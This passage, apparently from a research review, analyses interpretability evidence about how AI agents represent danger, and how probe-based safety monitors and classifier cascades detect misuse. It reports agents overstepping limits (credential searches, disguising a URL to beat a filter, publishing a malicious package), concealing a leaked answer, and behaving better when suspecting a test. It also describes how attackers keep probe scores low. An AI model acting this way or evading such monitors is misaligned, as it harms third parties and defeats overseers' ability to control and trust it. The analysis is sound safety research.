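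Under either interpretation, weakening the heads had a real effect, because it changed the answers as well as the probe's score. Yin, Leong and colleagues also changed both by cutting the reasoning short and making two of the models answer immediately. The probe's score then dropped less, and the models refused more often. In those models, at least part of the tendency to answer harmfully developed during the reasoning, while the probe's score was still high.

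## Danger signals when the model itself acts

An agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files for a user, can do harm that nobody asked for. When the request is innocent, the prompt contains nothing harmful for a signal at its end to reflect. It then matters whether the model represents the danger in its own next step, and whether that makes it stop or ask.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The company's researchers examined transcripts in which earlier versions of the model had taken destructive or unauthorised steps, either in training or in internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic believes that such actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version.

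The researchers interpret the model's activations using SAE features and an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer's descriptions can include made-up details, so the researchers give weight to a concept only when it appears consistently, especially across several tokens.

### What was active during the action

In the case where the model searched for credentials it did not have, a feature for security risks and data leaks became active as soon as the model began looking where it should not, and grew stronger as the search went on. Features for persisting after a failure, switching to a fallback method and responding to a reward were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. If so, the risk signal was overpowered, like the harm signal in a model that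 answers under attack. But Anthropic did not report suppressing the persistence features to see whether the model would stop.

In another session, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a setting that would bypass permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right, and a feature for policy violations was active at the time. It then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. The verbalizer, however, described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt as well, and the model gave up.

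In a third case, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it accidentally wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would not look suspicious. Features that responded to database work in general would have been active at both points, so these features seem to track something closer to the transgression.

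Anthropic presents the first two cases as representative of the model's overly aggressive behaviour, and describes concealment like that in the third as rare. But a few selected transcripts can't show how often the model does something destructive with no such feature active, or how often the features are active during legitimate work. For example, a feature for risky code should be active when an agent is legitimately testing a system's security. The cases also show only that the information can be decoded, so the researchers had to change it to find out what it does.

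### Why more of the signal can mean less of the action

Anthropic took the credential transcript, steered along the feature for unsafe and risky code, and had the model continue. Strengthening the feature strongly suppressed the search, though one might expect a feature associated with a bad action to produce more of it. The model often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to go on. This happened at steering strengths well below those that make the text incoherent.

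Steering in the opposite direction also suppressed the search, but the model did not refuse. It continued the task by ordinary means, without considering a search for the credentials.

In some other settings, moderately strengthening such a feature made the bad action more common, and refusal became the main response only at higher strengths. According to Anthropic, the features carry both the content of the action, which brings the idea to mind, and a negative connotation, which can trigger refusal if it is strong enough.

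A simple calculation shows how these two effects can produce a rise followed by a fall. Let $c$ be the probability that the model considers the action and $r$ the probability that it declines once it has considered it. Then

$$\text{rate of the bad action} = c\,(1 - r).$$

The numbers below are invented, but they have the shape that Anthropic describes.

| Strength of the feature | Considers the action | Declines, having considered it | Takes the action |
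|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Normal | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Moderately raised | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Strongly raised | 100% | 90% | 10% |

When the danger signal is raised moderately above normal, the model considers the action much more often and refuses only slightly more often, so it takes the action more. When the signal is raised further, the model takes the action less, because it was already considering it nearly as often as it could and refusals keep rising. The model takes the action equally rarely when the signal is suppressed and when it is strongly raised, but it never refuses in the first case and refuses nine times in ten in the second.

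The effect of slight steering depends on where the unsteered model starts on this curve. In the credential transcript, the model probably already thought of the search nearly every time, since the researchers picked a session in which it had carried one out. That would leave little room for an increase, which may be why Anthropic reported only a decrease.

The evidence for the negative connotation is weaker than the evidence for the curve. Anthropic compared the risky-code feature with its emotion vectors and found that the ten most similar were all negative and high-arousal, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. Those three each had a cosine of 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for under 2% of its squared length. The ten matches are also weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because vectors for hatred, disgust and rage presumably resemble each other.

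Mythos Preview may also have refused simply because it mistook the whole task for a request to write dangerous code. The researchers added the feature at every token, including the user's request, and Daniel and Andy's experiments on Gemma suggest that adding a feature to a harmless prompt can make a model misread it. Steering only on the tokens where the model proposes the action would help show whether it was refusing the user's request or judging its own plan.

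Random vectors would be a useful control here too, because their effects varied so much in Kwon's work, but Anthropic does not report any for this experiment. Disturbance alone is still unlikely to explain the whole result, since it would have to produce explicit refusals in one direction and ordinary work in the other.

A feature's role may also change as a model is trained. Steering along the same feature often had different effects at different stages of post-training, and Anthropic found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and how its activity shifted. The same level of activity could therefore accompany caution in one version of a model and recklessness in another.

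### Calm, frustration and caution

Another experiment examined irreversible actions that the user had not approved, such as deleting files or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it. Anthropic found real examples in internal Claude Code sessions, cut each transcript off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times. The model was generally less likely to take that step when it paused to think first.

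The researchers then steered with a large panel of vectors and found three groups with reliable effects.

| Steering towards | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | less | more |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | more | fewer |
| Careful personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | more | fewer |

A persona vector is made like an emotion vector, but from text that models write when told to act with a particular personality. A cautious persona makes an agent more careful, as expected, but calm unexpectedly makes it more destructive. Anthropic compares this to people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood. On this view, positive emotion vectors push the model to act now, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

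The effects look small. *Section 4b*, a set of reading notes on the system card, estimates from Anthropic's chart that steering towards positive emotions raised destructive actions by about 4%, and that steering towards negative emotions or careful personas lowered them by 5% to 6%. The chart compares steering towards a vector with steering away from it, so the change from the unsteered model would be smaller.

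The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the actions leading up to a destructive step with those leading up to a pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts. Vectors for positive emotions were more active before the destructive steps, and those for negative emotions and careful personas were less active. According to *Section 4b*, the difference in positive emotion activity grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five actions before the damage. This build-up would be useful to know about if it holds for single sessions and not only on average.

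Steering changed both deliberation and destructive behaviour, but this doesn't prove that the change in deliberation caused the change in behaviour. The emotion-concepts study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues suggests that steering might also act through the model's preferences. As Anthropic describes it, the researchers gave the model pairs of options from a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Positive emotion vectors were more active on the activities the model preferred, and steering with one while the model read an option increased its preference for that option. If this also holds for agents, a calm vector might make a destructive step more appealing whether or not the model deliberates first. Researchers could test this by steering while forcing the model either to deliberate every time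 or never to deliberate. If steering works only through deliberation, its effect on destructive behaviour should disappear in both cases.

Post-training seems to have affected persona vectors linked to rigour more than emotion vectors. On the same text, emotion vectors were about equally active in the base and final models, while the rigour-linked persona vectors were more active in the final model. Anthropic says this is consistent with post-training teaching the model to deliberate before it acts.

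Post-training changed the behaviour itself unevenly. Anthropic had both the base model and the final model continue transcripts cut off just before a misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most with post-training, while destructive actions and deception decreased modestly. However, the base model is an imperfect baseline because it tends to continue whatever it is given, and these transcripts may already have contained the beginnings of the misbehaviour.

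### Whether negative states protect or harm

The evidence is mixed on whether a slightly worried agent is safer. The results on frustration and paranoia could suggest that it is. In the study of Sonnet 4.5, the fear vector became more active as the situation a user described grew more dangerous, so the model represents threat in a way that could support caution. But steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail and cheat. Anthropic also treats distress as a potential cause of misaligned action, in the same system card that reports the protective effect of negative emotions.

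One way to reconcile these findings is to look at the kind of misconduct. Suppose an agent deliberates with probability $d$, and does the harmful thing with probability $p_1$ if it does not deliberate and $p_2$ if it does. Then

$$\text{rate of harm} = (1-d)\,p_1 + d\,p_2.$$

More deliberation helps only if $p_2$ is smaller than $p_1$. Deleting the wrong files is usually careless, so a moment's thought should prevent it. If $p_1$ is 40% and $p_2$ is 10%, raising $d$ from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the rate of harm from 31% to 22%. Blackmail takes planning, and a model that thinks longer about how to get out of a desperate position may be more likely to arrive at it. If $p_2$ is 50% instead, the same increase in $d$ raises the rate from 43% to 46%. Yan and colleagues found with Qwen3 that reasoning does not always make answers to requests safer either.

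The emotions may also differ in urgency, as well as in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are). Paranoia is a reason to hold back, whereas desperation is a reason to do whatever might work. A desperation vector probably carries some of that urgency, which could matter more than unpleasantness. Frustration fits this explanation poorly, because it was among the emotions that reduced destructive actions, even though one would expect a frustrated agent to force its way past obstacles.

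The two studies used different models, different tests and probably different steering strengths, so comparing them can't settle which of these explanations is right. A better test would steer one model towards fear, frustration and desperation at equal strength, and measure both careless damage and planned misconduct. The evidence so far doesn't show that negative states in general make an agent safer. The careful personas can raise caution directly, and they reduced destructive actions about as much as the negative emotions did.

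### Awareness of transgression in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its general-release version, Fable 5, reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reports that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them.

The main tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which includes an activation verbalizer like the earlier one. An investigating model used it on transcripts that other checks had flagged as worrying, and was told to look for places where the internal signals did not match the stated reasoning. In one case, the model under study had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter had rejected its first attempt to fetch a web page. It then disguised the address so the filter would not recognise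 it, while its visible reasoning described this step as a check on whether the network could be reached. The NLA's output described that text as a deliberate trick to bypass the filter. In another case, the model described an image it could not see, and the NLA's output indicated that the model represented the description as made up.

These cases go a little further than those from Mythos Preview, because the model's visible reasoning was innocent while its activations suggested something different. "Aware" is still a strong word for what the method can support. Anthropic cautions that NLAs can hallucinate, and that on their own they show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. A model that has just written a disguised web address could represent "bypassing a filter" because such addresses are usually used for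 that.

### Harm acknowledged and the action taken anyway

Later in 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

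Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test whether the danger of a real target would have stopped it, the researchers returned to the point just before it committed to its plan, strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model.

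A single line of output stating unambiguously that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route in every run. In 22% of runs, though, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it. Recognition may therefore need to be nearly certain before it controls the action, at least when the model has a strong reason to carry on and can use doubt as an excuse.

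How recently the model had read a warning also mattered. The researchers inserted a warning that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the warning and the harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model's continued activity evidently weakened the instruction. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The effect resembles, on a much larger scale, Kwon's finding that restoring a harm signal late in a compliant answer has little effect.

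The model's stated view of the danger also changed. When the researchers interrupted the original run at different points and asked about real-world effects, Mythos 5 acknowledged them in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to the plan. This fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero when the package was published, although the evidence had not become weaker. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output from the incident on its own, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the model in the incident clearly made that judgement for about 1%. This resembles how reasoning models abandon a harm judgement as they reason, but it happened over hours of work instead of a few sentences.

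It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 still represented the danger internally. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, NLA descriptions contained a signal that it was real. Another tool compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, against 8.2% in matched text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of unspoken doubt.

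The researchers also looked for rationalisation in answers where Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%). They point out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" has an innocent explanation, because the model was writing out an argument for continuing.

In another of the incidents, an internal research model attacked outside systems and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when they made the company look fictitious. It always backed off when they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. As with answers to requests, what is written in the model's reasoning seems to affect the outcome far more than the evidence it has seen.

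For Claude Opus 4.7, the deciding factor was permission rather than danger. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An agent can correctly represent its target as real and vulnerable and still do harm because it is wrong about what it is allowed to do. A detector of harm or risk might miss that mistake.

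### Caution or suspicion of a test

An agent may hold back in a safety test because it represents the situation as dangerous, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. These causes are hard to separate because dangerous situations look like tests. In its audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that unspoken awareness of being evaluated was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had extensive autonomy in a high-stakes setting, or came across something unethical during an ordinary task.

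One simulated user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its visible reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the activation verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation. The refusal could have come from the model's representation of the proliferation danger or from its representation of the conversation as an evaluation.

Awareness of this kind appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, usually without the model mentioning it. In Claude Code sessions from internal use, it appeared in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. The emotion-steering results came from real coding sessions, so suspicion of a test is a poor explanation for them, but it could explain much more of the good behaviour in audits.

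To measure how much suspicion of a test affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three vectors in an earlier version of Mythos Preview that represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Helping users with misuse increased most, following harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased less, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, so suspicion of a test explains some of its caution but probably not most of it.

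That inference depends on the vectors representing only what their names suggest. Prompts about agents that are being monitored, or that behave differently when unobserved, are likely to mention misconduct and risk. If the resulting vectors overlap with the model's representation of harm, suppressing them would also weaken its recognition of danger, which would make it help more with misuse. Anthropic built its control vectors from neutral sentences, such as ones about a train arriving or leaving, so they can't rule this out. A control vector built from prompts that mention danger but not testing would be more informative.

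Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Although a model has reason to be careful if it thinks its conduct is being graded, it has reason to think it can't hurt anyone if it believes its targets are simulated. Mythos 5 justified its attack this way. When Anthropic recreated the incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

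The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

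An outside experiment suggests that awareness of being tested matters more in the latest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work with one line in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 had held back because it represented cheating as wrong, the added line should have made little difference.

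Anthropic now scores its audit transcripts for whether internal signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. This connection appeared in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. The 43% could include both transcripts in which the model behaved well because it suspected a test and transcripts in which it attacked a target because it thought the target was simulated.

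## Reading the signal as a safety monitor

A developer can use a danger signal as a warning even when the signal doesn't change what the model does. The models in Kwon's experiments answered attacked prompts that a probe had scored as clearly harmful, and a program watching that probe could have raised an alarm. The monitor only needs a signal that separates dangerous exchanges from ordinary ones, but the signal has to work on real traffic, where nearly all requests are harmless, some are extremely long, and a few users are trying to avoid detection.

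### From activations to an alarm

A model computes activations for every token it reads or writes. A probe monitor uses these activations, from one or more layers, to score each token, so it adds little computation. A linear probe needs about one multiplication and one addition for each number in an activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probing every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

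The monitor then has to combine the token scores into a single number. Averaging them is simplest but works badly on long inputs. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a 50-token dangerous request whose tokens score 4 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.975, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 raises no alarm. If the monitor averages over every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, it gets 4 and raises the alarm.

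In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared averaging with a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens:

$$m_t = \tfrac12 s_t + \tfrac12 m_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and the monitor uses the highest $m_t$. The task was to detect prompts that sought information about biological weapons. Plain averaging did worse than a separate classifier that cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model. The moving average did better than a classifier that cost 2% as much, though not as well as one that cost 9%.

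Taking the maximum score across a prompt makes false alarms more likely as the prompt gets longer, because every extra token is another chance of a high score by accident. If each harmless stretch of text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt with 1,000 independent stretches has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and one with 100,000 has a 63% chance.

Developers usually set the threshold by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate, running the monitor on harmless traffic, and picking the score that only that share of the traffic exceeds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in most of its comparisons. The threshold keeps false alarms at the chosen rate only while the traffic resembles the data used to set it.

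### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes for high-stakes situations on Llama-3.3-70B. These probes are a good test of whether a monitor can work on data unlike its training data. All the training examples came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on tell-tale words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous messages and any that a word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". This filtering addresses the weakness that Wang, Wei and colleagues found in harm probes, though it can't rule out subtler shortcuts.

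The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 across six quite different test datasets, which included chatbot conversations, medical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and tasks in which a model uses software tools. They ranked conversations better than language models with 1 billion parameters and about as well as several with 8 to 12 billion, using around a millionth of the compute. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

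A prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower AUC than the probes but caught more high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use, so the monitor with the higher AUC can be the worse one in practice.

Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. This is practical because a company can label a few dozen of its own conversations and retrain a probe with little compute. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so those models might have improved as much with them.

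Hand-written prompts revealed some of the probe's weaknesses. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". Its score for a request for help harassing people fell when that request followed one for a holiday itinerary. This drop resembles the dilution problem in long prompts.

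Real traffic is probably harder than these tests. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers discarded cases that it found ambiguous. Human labels agreed substantially with GPT-4o's, but people disagreed about what counts as high-stakes. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, a far higher share than a public chatbot would normally receive.

### When misuse is rare

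The share of alarms that are real depends on how common misuse is. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, and that a monitor catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that are misuse and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 that are harmless, so about 0.9% of its alarms would be real.

| | Misuse flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
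|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms from the single check are real. On a test set that is half misuse, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, so a good result on balanced data can be very misleading.

The improvement from a further check is easiest to see in odds. One check multiplies the odds that a request is misuse by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

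$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx 0.009.$$

A second independent check with the same rates multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 0.81, or a probability of 45%. Requiring both checks also lowers the share of misuse caught from 90% to 81%.

The second check helps much less if it reacts to the same alarming words as the first, because it will then confirm many of the first check's mistakes. If it wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 harmless requests remain flagged, and only 7.5% of the alarms are real. Two monitors that make different mistakes can therefore be more useful than two that are individually more accurate but make the same mistakes.

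The base rate also affects how a system should respond to an alarm. Refusing 10,000 harmless requests in every million would annoy many users, but sending those requests to a slower and more accurate classifier takes only some extra computation. Cascades use this approach, running a probe on every exchange and a language model only on those the probe flags.

McKenzie and colleagues tested cascades that send the conversations with scores nearest the median to a language model and average the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the cascade worked as well as using that model on every conversation, although the model judged only 40% of them. Selecting conversations near the median is a sensible way to find uncertain cases when half of the data is high-stakes. But if only 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a conversation near the median is almost certainly harmless, so a deployed cascade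 would need to select conversations with much higher scores.

### Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into live versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which was carried out on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's input. These requests are difficult to detect because a programmer checking their own code for weaknesses can write much the same request as an attacker.

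Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the error rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the rate of missed attacks, and 2 for the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. The weight on ordinary traffic is large because attacks are rare.

The main technical problem was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones would have cost about 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on requests surrounded by program code. The ordinary prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

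| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

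An attention probe learns which tokens are important and gives them more weight in the average. This was evidently not enough when a short request was surrounded by hundreds of thousands of other tokens. Using the maximum instead of the average caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, as expected if each token adds another chance of a false alarm.

The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, combines the two approaches. If $a_j$ is the importance of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its danger score, each part of the probe computes

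$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

The probe takes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a short dangerous passage, and a single odd token has less effect than it would under a plain maximum. The probe did nearly as well on long prompts as one trained on them.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. The two designs they picked for comparison both used maxima in a similar way, and the better one performed about as well as the rolling attention probe. The automated search reached a similar solution, which suggests that the choice of pooling matters, not just the details of one hand-made design.

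Better pooling fixes the length problem, but the researchers conclude that a probe also needs varied training data to generalise broadly. Their data included ordinary traffic, short attacks, harmless questions about past security incidents, conversations that gradually become malicious, and similar conversations that stay harmless. Even so, the rolling attention probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and no monitor was best on every test set.

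The adversarial results were mixed. On a set of known jailbreaks that none of the probes had seen in training, the rolling attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a story, and kept only the cases where the monitored model's answer was harmful. The probe missed 42% of these, Flash 21% and Pro 34%. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

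A cascade pairs the probe with a language model. The monitor accepts a request if the probe's score is below a low threshold, flags it if the score is above a high one, and sends only the requests in between to Gemini. With Gemini Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges for the errors overlap, so the reduction in error is much less certain than the saving.

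### Probes in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses probes in a similar way, but its probes also monitor the model's reply. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The original system judged prompts and replies separately, so attackers could disguise a reply to look harmless without its prompt. Judging the prompt and reply together fixed much of this weakness but took 50% more computation, so Anthropic turned to probes to reduce it.

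A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it has to decide before it has seen the end, but its training examples have only one label for the whole exchange. Imagine two replies that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes dangerous. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's error the weight

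$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that the probe scores as clearly harmless then hardly count, so the probe can call the opening paragraph harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless reply, on the other hand, counts heavily. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents a single spike from blocking a reply.

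Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around earlier safeguards. A probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, nearly matching a much larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which would be a problem for biologists if a probe alone decided what to block.

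The probe and the classifier made less correlated mistakes than two classifiers of different sizes did, which gives a cascade the partial independence it needs. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. This may be because the probe uses what the main model has computed, while both classifiers use only the text.

In the full system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the classifier. An escalated exchange's final score is 55% the probe's score and 45% the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system alongside its live service throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the combined score cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were misuse, as in the example above, at most a fifth of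 the flagged exchanges could be misuse.

The table compares the system with its predecessors. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
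| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first published version. This saving is clear, but the evidence that the new system is also the most robust is weaker. The one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is hardly different from the 1.7 expected at the rate of the cascade without a probe. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, the expected number is only 3.7. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade it replaced.

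An attacker can bypass the classifier in a cascade by keeping the probe's score low, as the 2025 study of classifiers that use less compute had pointed out. Averaging can't fix this weakness, but a low threshold for escalation makes it harder to exploit, which is presumably one reason to escalate 5.5% of traffic when only 0.05% ends up flagged.

Anthropic also used probes to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for cyber misuse, and sorted the uses into three categories. The most serious covers activities that are rarely innocent, such as developing computer worms. The middle category covers high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits, and the last covers common work that could still do harm, such as finding vulnerabilities. These categories address the base-rate problem, because an alarm about worms is much more likely to indicate misuse than one about vulnerabilities. Anthropic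 didn't block any exchanges based on these alarms, because only vetted partners had access. It planned to block the most serious category, and in many or most cases the middle one, for generally available models with strong cyber abilities.

### Looking for the signal where attacks leave it

A model can answer a request that it represents as harmful, so a detector may do better if it avoids reading the harm signal where attacks weaken it. Latent Guard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, reads the activation at the last token of the instruction, where they found that the model represents harm separately from refusal. It labels a request harmful if this activation is closer to those of known harmful requests than to those of harmless ones.

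Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model built for this purpose. A backup is most useful on requests like these. But all of these prompts were harmful, so the 75% is a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms. Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard's overall results as competitive with Llama Guard 3 and better in some cases. Latent Guard also reads the signal at the position where the wording of the final token can distort a harm direction, so it needs testing on prompts with matched endings.

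In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues argue that a detector should follow the signal across many tokens and layers. They copied activations from a request about a bomb into the run for a matching request about a cake, one position at a time, and checked whether the model refused. Across 40 such pairs, copying worked best in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the dangerous word. It worked less well at later tokens, and in the example they examined most closely, copying at the final token only partly recovered the refusal. Later in the prompt, the positions that could trigger refusal were in deeper layers.

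An attack that adds text after a request can't change the activations at earlier tokens, so the signal there should survive. Hu and colleagues built a detector, SALO, to find it. SALO slides small filters over the activations, each covering three layers and two to five tokens, and keeps the strongest response. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that SALO and a linear probe each detected, with both thresholds set to give false alarms on 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

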